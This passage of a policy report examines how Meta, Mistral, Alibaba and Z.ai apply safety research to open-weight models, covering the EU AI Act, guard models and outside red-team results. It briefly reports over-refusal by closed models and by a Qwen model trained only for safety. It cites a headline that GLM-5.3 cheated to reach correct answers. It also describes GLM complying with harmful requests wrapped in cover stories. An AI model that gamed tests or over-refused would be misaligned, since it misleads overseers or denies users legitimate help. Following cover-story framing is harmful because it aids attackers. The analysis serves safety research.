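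Zuckerberg treats the safety and commercial reasons for alignment as the same. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that he argued in September that people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, so laboratories that neglect alignment will fall behind. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, added that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm. The commercial incentive is strong for reliability and honesty, which customers notice, but weaker for resistance to tampering, since the victims of an attack may not be customers. Legal pressure also has limits. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

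Meta has also committed to giving its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

Zuckerberg also cited a delay as evidence that Meta puts safety first. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his September statement that Meta had postponed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews. If so, Meta accepted a commercial cost. But it is unclear which release he meant, because Meta uses the name for both a product and a family of models. The explanation also comes from Zuckerberg himself, and he did not link the delay to the risks of publishing weights.

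## Mistral: safety duties under European law

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the only developer among these cases that is based in the European Union. If law can get developers to apply safety research to open-weight models, the effect should be easiest to find at Mistral. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Meta declined to sign, yet it has published far less about safety than Meta or OpenAI.

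### Mistral's documents before Large 4

In the paper on its first model, Mistral 7B (2023), Mistral relied on a system message telling the model to avoid harmful content. With that message, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the test. Anyone running the model could leave the message out, and Mistral warned in the model card for the chat version that this version had no moderation mechanisms.

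In December 2023, Mistral released a chat version of Mixtral trained with DPO, a preference-training method that a Stanford paper had introduced less than seven months earlier. This is a clear case of published alignment research reaching an open-weight model, although Mistral presented DPO as a way to make the model follow instructions.

Mistral wrote less about safety as its models grew. Its model card for Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from December 2025, has no safety section. OpenAI had released gpt-oss four months earlier, so the gpt-oss documents are a reasonable guide to what a developer could report at the time.

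| Item | OpenAI on gpt-oss | Mistral's card for Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of hazardous data | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Not mentioned |
| Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | Not mentioned |
| Responses to harmful requests | Results in 11 categories | Not mentioned |
| Biology and cyber risks | Tests after malicious fine-tuning | Not mentioned |
| Outside review | Three reviewers, 22 recommendations | Not mentioned |
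| Advice to deployers | Add safeguards to match OpenAI's own services | Write a clear system message and limit the number of tools |

Large 3 may still refuse harmful requests, but outsiders have little other evidence to judge it by. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data, no training code and no paper. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data, and quoted its policy that "We do not communicate on our training datasets".

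### What came with Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, a 1-trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that the weights were due on 27 October. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A compressed version runs on four data-centre processors.

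This time Mistral included a safety result in its release announcement. It reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from 95% for the preview. The figure averages results on the cyber prompts in three public tests of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Among the other open models Mistral tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest at 94%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51%.

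Mistral ran this comparison itself and tested only the model as released, not versions with fine-tuned or abliterated weights. Mistral does not appear to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of Large 4 or results on biological weapons.

The preview did give Mistral time to test the model before releasing its weights. According to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tried it in real settings. *Mistral uvádí Large 4*, from the Czech trade site Computertrends, adds that these partners had a version with reduced moderation and extended cyber capabilities. This is close to staged deployment, which Casper and colleagues found at none of ten developers in 2025.

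It's unclear how much this testing could have changed the decision to release. Mistral had announced the month of release before the testing finished, and it used the same three weeks to improve the model's coding. In Mistral's announcement, the consultancy Booz Allen praises the model's ability to find flaws in source code. This is evidence that Large 4 is useful, but it doesn't show that its weights were safe to publish.

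### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these rules start to apply at 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. Above 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

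Developers of open-source models below the higher threshold are partly exempt. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the exemption covers the documentation duties but not the copyright duties, and it ends when a model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and basic information about the model. The research licence Mistral used for Large 2 in 2024 would probably not have qualified, because it restricted commercial use.

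| Duty | Closed, below systemic risk | Open-source, below systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents and securing the model | No | No | Yes |

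So the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require a smaller open-source developer to train its models to refuse harmful requests, filter hazardous biology from training data, or test resistance to tampering. The rules address those subjects only for models above the threshold.

On its legal site, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Whether that is right depends on how much text Mistral trained it on, which outsiders can't check. A common estimate of training compute is

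$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of training tokens. Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 41 trillion tokens. Large 4 uses 52 billion and would get there at about 32 trillion, before counting its reinforcement learning.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell processors. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for that hardware, the cluster would cross the threshold in about a month. Large 4 therefore probably falls under the systemic-risk rules, although it's unclear how Mistral has classified it.

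### The Code's safety chapter

The Act does not specify how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risk. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with systemic-risk models.

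Signatories to the safety chapter agree to write a framework for assessing and managing risks, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. METR (2025) published an example framework covering the four risks the chapter singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art.

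This is the most direct legal route by which safety research reaches open-weight models. The chapter calls for protections that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Its suggested measures include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and initially withholding the weights. Developers choose among these based on how they plan to release the model. Refusal training would be hard to defend as the only protection for a dangerous open-weight model, because fine-tuning easily removes it.

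Even a company that does everything the chapter requires may leave little public evidence of compliance. The AI Office receives the full framework and reports, while the public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could have sent the AI Office test results for Large 4 that it has not published.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed by January 2026, having objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

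Companies that refuse to sign still have these duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other means. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

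A recall would not reach copies of Large 4 that people already have, so the Commission's powers are most useful before release, when it can still ask for tests or better protections.

### The missing framework

Before the Code existed, Mistral had promised a safety framework by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among six companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework. Mistral does not appear to have published one since, so there are no public risk thresholds or rules on open weights to compare with Meta's.

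The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine companies. The institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, had seven experts grade evidence gathered up to 3 June. Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.3, an F. It failed five of the six areas and got a D- in the sixth, sharing information. Meta, which had refused the Code but published a framework and test results, came fourth with 1.32.

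The index partly measures how much companies disclose, so a company with good unpublished safety work would score badly, and Mistral did not submit answers to the index's survey. But the experts also criticised Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks, which more disclosure would not improve. This evidence all predates Large 4.

Readers might not learn much from a published framework either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider it examined below 25% on defining how much risk the provider would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

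### Outside tests of Mistral's models

The most serious outside results date from 2025, when the security company Enkrypt AI compared two Pixtral models, which handle images as well as text, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Euronews reported the results under the headline *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, where the comparison is with OpenAI. In one case Pixtral-Large answered a request about persuading a child to meet, then added that the information was for education and prevention. Mistral told Euronews that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the results.

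The ratio may be this large partly because the comparison models rarely failed. It's still a bad result, because the model failed to make the basic refusals that ordinary users rely on, and nobody had to retrain it to get the answers. Mistral has had public child-safety commitments since 2024, including user reporting, though this does little for downloaded copies.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs safety benchmarks, reported a more favourable result. It rated a French-language system, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, "Very Good", meaning that it gave unsafe answers less than half as often as a reference system. The rating applies to the model combined with a filter, so it does not show how well the downloaded weights behave alone.

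### Mistral's case for openness

Mistral argues that open weights protect customers from losing access to AI they depend on. In the foreword to Mistral's proposals for Europe, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns that dependence on foreign technology leaves the continent vulnerable. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses that share this worry. Their worry has some basis, since the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, only days after its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts.

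Mistral makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. A closed model's refusals can stop a defender from investigating a real attack. Hugging Face ran into this problem after a breach and turned to open models. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Large 4 preview scored 82% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, in part because they declined tasks. Some of Mistral's customers already use Large 4 to test their own applications for weaknesses.

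The same skill helps attackers, who can reproduce a flaw without patching it. Mistral could argue that releasing Large 4 added little risk, since two Chinese open models scored higher on the broader cyber index in Mistral's own announcement. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss, but only after retraining the model to be harmful and measuring the result.

Mensch has also argued for lighter rules. In 2023 he said that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models, because companies selling products would demand safe models from their suppliers. In July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main duties for two years. His 2023 argument works reasonably well for a bank or hospital that buys a model, but not for a criminal who downloads one, because the criminal can use the weights without going through a regulated product. The Future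 of Life Institute's reviewers accuse Mistral's leaders of downplaying the risks of advanced AI without offering a strategy for controlling it.

### Documents or better safeguards?

The law has most clearly affected what Mistral discloses about its training data. Despite its policy of not discussing datasets, the company now publishes the summaries the Act requires. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 8B, Mistral discloses using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including public datasets and user data. In its assessment *Ministral 3 3B*, the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for that model a C for transparency (57.93%), partly because Mistral had not listed the websites it had crawled.

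These summaries are a poor way to find out whether a developer removed hazardous knowledge from its training data. In the Commission's template, developers describe how they removed illegal content, but most scientific papers about dangerous viruses are legal. Mistral could complete the template properly without filtering any of the material that *Deep Ignorance* removed.

The evidence that the Act affected Mistral's technical work is much weaker. Large 4's refusals and its three-week preview both fit measures in the Code, and Mistral released the model after the Commission's enforcement powers began. But Mistral sells Large 4 to security teams and governments, which have their own reasons to want a model that can tell defence from attack, and the preview also brought in customers and feedback. No public document links the refusals or the preview to the Act. Mistral adopted DPO before the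 Act was in force, so research and commercial demand better explain that choice.

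## Alibaba's Qwen: safety documentation in a widely copied family

Many developers build models on Alibaba's Qwen family, so Alibaba's safety training, or the lack of it, can affect people who have never heard of Qwen. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has published Qwen weights in sizes from less than 1 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters. It has documented its guard models thoroughly but has published much less about the safety training of its main models. Its most specific claims about removing dangerous knowledge concern Qwen4-Max, a 2026 model that outsiders cannot download.

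### How many models build on Qwen

In a spring 2026 review of open-source AI, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. The count includes compressed copies and abandoned experiments, so it doesn't show how many people use these models. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November, also put Qwen among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Figures for Chinese models include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, so they are a poor measure of Qwen's own share.

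The safeguards a derivative inherits depend on which model its developer starts from. For many sizes, Alibaba publishes both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned model, which has also been trained to hold conversations. Both have any gaps left by data filtering, but only the instruction-tuned model has been trained to refuse requests.

Alibaba's researchers needed harmful answers as training examples for a guard model. Their instruction-tuned models rarely produced any, so they used Qwen2.5-72B-Base instead. A company that builds a chatbot on a base model therefore has to add its own refusal training.

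Starting from the instruction-tuned model is safer, but further training can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. The best-known experiment on this used other companies' models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses. The share of responses given the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5.

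The size of the effect may be quite different in current Qwen models. But the experiment shows why a hospital or law firm that adapts Qwen to its own documents should retest the model's refusals afterwards.

### What Alibaba disclosed about Qwen3

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes labelling more than 30 trillion of them by educational value, field, domain and safety, and using the labels to filter and mix the data. It does not explain what counted as unsafe or how much data Alibaba removed. Casper and colleagues' survey counted Qwen3 among the six models with some data curation on the basis of brief mentions like this one. The report lacks the detail another developer would need to copy the filter, or an outsider would need to tell whether it covered hazardous biology.

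After pretraining, the larger models went through four more stages. Alibaba first taught them to reason at length, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Third, it combined detailed reasoning and quick replies in one model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

The last stage included preference training, with a reward model that Alibaba trained on human preference data. Meta used the same basic method for Llama 2 but trained a separate reward model for safety. Alibaba says its preference training was meant to make answers more helpful, engaging and natural. The stage's other aims were following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools and handling specialised tasks, but Alibaba does not list refusing harmful requests as an aim.

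Alibaba also uses "alignment" narrowly when it reports results. Its alignment tests for Qwen3 cover instruction-following, general conversation and writing, but not how the model responds to dangerous requests. Alibaba used published alignment research in Qwen3, but mainly to make it a better assistant.

Alibaba probably trained Qwen3 to refuse harmful requests, since its researchers later described their instruction-tuned models as "safety-aligned". Without an account of the method, outsiders have to test the weights to judge it. OpenAI did some of this testing for hazardous biology when it compared Qwen 3 Thinking with an altered version of its own gpt-oss.

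### Qwen3Guard's three labels

Alibaba's strongest safety documentation is the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It describes a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which Alibaba released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Of the two versions, Qwen3Guard-Gen checks a complete prompt or answer, and Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

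Most earlier guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, label content only as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some deployers would allow and others would block. Deployers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A children's tutoring service might choose strict mode, while a company that helps novelists might choose loose mode.

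The guard also labels the type of harm, with categories that include violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation, plus jailbreak attempts in users' prompts. Another category covers false political information about government actions, historical events or public figures. This category could help a deployer limit disinformation or help a government suppress disputed accounts of history, depending on who decides what is false.

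Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard-Gen on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. The team used language models to generate many of the examples. It paired dangerous questions with similar harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not react to wording alone. The team labelled the examples by combining the judgments of several Qwen models through voting, and people checked a sample.

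To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. Each pair then labelled the half it was not trained on. The team marked an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed.

### How well the guard performs

Alibaba compared Qwen3Guard with other guard models using average F1 scores, which the table gives on a scale of 0 to 100. Alibaba's averages use whichever mode did better on each test, so the third column gives averages for strict mode alone, calculated from the same results.

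| Content checked | Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each test | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode only | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | WildGuard 7B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 79.4 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 83.6 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 70.7 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 68.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 85.9 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.2 |

A deployer normally has to choose one Qwen3Guard mode without knowing which suits the next request. When limited to one mode, Qwen3Guard is no better than PolyGuard at checking English prompts, but it is clearly better at checking answers. Other researchers have also used the Qwen family to build safeguards, such as PolyGuard-Qwen.

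Qwen3Guard's large lead in Chinese depends partly on a test of politically sensitive content that Alibaba built. On Chinese prompts from that test, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode and Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. The other companies had not trained their guards on Alibaba's political policy, so this is not a fair comparison of general ability.

### Stopping an answer partway through

Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies each token as the main model produces it. It can therefore act sooner than a guard that checks only complete answers, which may intervene after the user has already read something harmful. It flags an answer once two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms from a single token.

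Training this version required labels for the exact point at which an answer becomes harmful. The team cut off each harmful answer after successive tokens and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A larger Qwen model then had to classify the text up to that token as unsafe, because the other models might have added harmful continuations to a harmless opening.

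In about 86% of 813 test answers, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Flagging was harder when the model wrote out its reasoning first. In about two-thirds of 569 such cases, the guard caught the problem within the first 128 tokens. On average, it was only about two points less accurate than the version that reads whole answers.

Downloaders can run Qwen without Qwen3Guard, so the guard is most useful to companies that want to protect their own users or check a model they have adapted. Researchers also use it for testing. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety in medical models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version to judge answers.

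### Using the guard to train Qwen

Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard to change the behaviour of Qwen3-4B through reinforcement learning on prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. This use matters more for inheritance because the change is stored in the weights, so models built from them can inherit it.

In one version, the model earned a reward only if the guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. It learned to refuse almost everything. A second version used this reward:

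$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the helpfulness score that a separate model gives the answer. A refusal usually receives a higher reward than an unsafe answer but a lower one than a safe and useful answer. Training therefore encourages safe help, such as explaining how to store a chemical safely when a user asks how to misuse it.

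The team tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid rewarding a model that had simply learned to please Qwen3Guard, it used two other judges. These are the percentages when the model answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by a larger Qwen3 model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
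| Rewarded only for safety | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

The first row shows that the existing safety training in the ordinary release of Qwen3-4B left a lot of room for improvement. Many of the test prompts are jailbreaks, however, so the scores don't show how the model responds to plain requests. Training with the combined reward achieved most of the possible improvement, although the two judges' scores differ on how much. It also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

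Alibaba published the improved model as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so developers can build on it instead of the original. Unmodified copies should keep the safer behaviour, but deliberate retraining would probably remove it. The experiment covers only one small model and isn't evidence that Alibaba trained its flagship models the same way.

Qwen3Guard clearly adopts published safety techniques. Alibaba's researchers cite Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard as earlier guard models. They generated prompts with Self-Instruct, a published method, and based their token labels on work by Zhang and colleagues (2025). Their tests include XSTest, which exposed Llama 2's excessive refusals, and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They also connected the streaming guard to CARE, a method that members of the Qwen team had helped develop, which rewinds an unsafe answer and tries again. Published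 research explains these design choices better than law does, though a cloud company also has a commercial reason to offer its customers a filter.

### Specific claims for a closed model

Alibaba claimed more for Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November 2026. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, reports that Alibaba filtered the training data by "task intent", removing material about cyberattacks and keeping material about finding and repairing flaws. It also added safety datasets and later training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

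| Subject | Qwen3, open weights, 2025 | Qwen4-Max, closed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Safety labels helped with filtering | Offensive cyber material removed |
| Training against harmful requests | Not among the listed aims of the final stage | Additional training on weapons risks |
| Red-teaming or expert review | Not part of the training stages described | Review by Alibaba's own experts |
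| Dangerous capabilities | Not among the listed groups of tests | Internal tests found no evidence of significant help with dangerous tasks |

According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), the expert review concluded that Qwen4-Max had become much better at cyber defence and considerably safer against offensive use. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports the finding about dangerous tasks. Both are Alibaba's assessments of its own product. Outsiders can query the model through Alibaba's service, but without the weights they cannot retrain it to test whether the offensive knowledge is really missing.

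It is also unclear when in training the filtering took place. "Task intent" could describe documents in the pretraining data or the exercises Alibaba later used to teach the model programming. Leaving attacks out of the later exercises would be a weaker protection if Qwen4-Max had already learned about them in pretraining.

The law is also an incomplete explanation because of the timing. China's draft ban on exporting certain AI attack tools appeared only in October, probably too late to have prompted Alibaba to filter Qwen4-Max's pretraining data. Alibaba may still have anticipated the ban or changed the later training in response. Moonshot and Tencent announced similar cyber measures in the same two months, so Alibaba was also keeping up with competitors.

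Even this limited disclosure is unusual. An October report by the research company SemiAnalysis, cited by Kiến Thức, found that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 3.6% of 857 released models. That figure is not specific to Qwen.

### Why the flagship closed, opened and closed again

Alibaba was already withholding the weights of its largest models before anyone was discussing Qwen4-Max's cyber skills. It kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes that 2026 model as proprietary. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was the exception among these Max models because Alibaba made its weights downloadable. The company previewed it in Shanghai and offered it through its API from 2 August.

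Competition is a good explanation for that opening. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Moonshot and Z.ai trading the open-weight lead while Alibaba was absent, and the preview came days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Three months later, Alibaba again withheld its flagship's weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships". The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max and for the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba called its flagship in May 2025, but not for Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max.

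Alibaba does not appear to have given a public reason for withholding Qwen4-Max. Ding and Anderson report the decision alongside the new cyber restrictions but quote no explanation from the company. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* suggests that Alibaba can keep its flagship closed while maintaining an open platform with smaller models. The outlet's interpretation fits Alibaba's business, because customers who want the best Qwen model have to use Alibaba's services.

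Safety may have contributed to Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Whatever its motive, a closed model lets the company block users and update its filters. But if Alibaba believed its finding that Qwen4-Max had become safer against offensive use, cyber risk alone would be a weak reason to withhold it after releasing Qwen3.8-Max. Commercial motives explain the company's release pattern since 2025 at least as well, so the decision is not good evidence that safety research changed its release policy.

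The smaller models have more influence on what other developers inherit, since few teams can run 2.4 trillion parameters. In December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model in the Qwen4 series. HeadTopics' *Alibaba veröffentlicht Open-Weight-Modell Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a summary of a heise report, says the model has 35 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them at a time and has an Apache 2.0 licence. The article describes it as essentially a smaller version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so one cannot infer from the Qwen4 name that it had the same data filtering as Qwen4-Max.

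Alibaba leaves much of the remaining work to the people who adapt these models. Its *Model Governance* places responsibility for Qwen's use on "the people and organizations who deploy it" and requires a qualified professional to review high-risk decisions in areas such as healthcare and law. Deployers can take on that responsibility properly only if they know which safeguards the model started with. Alibaba could help deployers of Qwen4-35B-A3B most by disclosing whether it removed the offensive cyber material from that model's data too, and by publishing refusal rates before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

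## Z.ai's GLM: a signed safety pledge and the test results

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign an international safety pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. If voluntary pledges lead developers to use safety research, the effect should show in Z.ai's GLM models, but the evidence that it does is weak. Downloaded copies of GLM refuse openly malicious requests, and Z.ai delayed a release over cyber risks in August 2026. But the delay came more than two years after the pledge, and Z.ai does not appear to have published refusal results for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

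Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### What the two pledges ask

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies accepted in Seoul. The commitments encourage companies to decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would be unacceptable and to plan what they will do if a model reaches them. Signatories also promise to search their own models for severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for security. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI also signed.

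In December 2024 a Chinese think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, announced a domestic version, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, whose 17 first signatories included DeepSeek. The Chinese text contains similar promises about red-teaming, transparency and security, sometimes in identical wording, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired it. Both documents also call for more research on the risks of large models.

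These promises cover processes and disclosure, so a company could keep all of them without filtering hazardous text from its training data or making its weights harder to tamper with. A pledge can affect the models only indirectly, for instance if red-teaming finds a problem that the company then decides to fix.

### The documents Z.ai has published

Like Mistral, Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it does not appear to have published one for its own releases. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and names frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credits the same five companies with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. Z.ai's nearest equivalent is the set of recommendations for open-weight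 developers that it wrote with Concordia AI, but they do not show what Z.ai did for GLM.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk than in the previous edition of the index, although reviewers still thought companies' disclosures fell short. But Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026, so outsiders had to run those tests themselves.

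### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The non-profit SaferAI ran one of the best-known of these tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber skills. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

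How much a result like this shows about the weights depends on how the tester accessed the model. A tester who uses the developer's API, the interface that lets other programs query a model, is testing a whole service, which may include filters and hidden instructions. An API test with no refusals is fairly good evidence about downloaded copies, provided that the service runs the same weights with similar instructions, because neither the filters nor the model stopped the requests. An API test with many refusals is much weaker evidence, because the refusals may have come from filters that downloaders never receive.

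CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and running it on its own servers with no added filters. It therefore tested the model as a downloader would get it, before any tampering.

### Why zero refusals is not a refusal rate

GLM gives very different results on capability and refusal benchmarks, so SaferAI's finding does not mean that GLM-5.2 answers everything. A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs tasks, which need not include any sign of harmful intent. A refusal benchmark consists of requests that a safe model should decline.

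The table includes tests of GLM-5.3, the August successor. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, ran its tests on the official released weights. The Anthropic results come from Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

| Tester | Model | What the tester asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
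| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks that involve building an attack on known browser flaws | Refused none |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Refused none |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Openly harmful requests | Refused |
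| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Harmful requests with a misleading cover story | Complied with 64% |

GLM seems to respond more to stated intent than to the task, so an attacker can get help by not mentioning the purpose, without jailbreaking or abliterating the model. This is difficult to fix through refusal training alone, because a security professional testing a company's own network may ask for the same work. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work, but nobody can impose that check on a downloaded copy.

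The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. Suppose a model refuses one in five tasks of a certain kind, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no refusals in 13 tasks is

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$$

or about one in 18. Irregular's result makes a high refusal rate on such attacks unlikely, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, with their filters switched on. Some of the difference may therefore come from those filters, and it is unclear how much comes from weaker refusal training at Z.ai.

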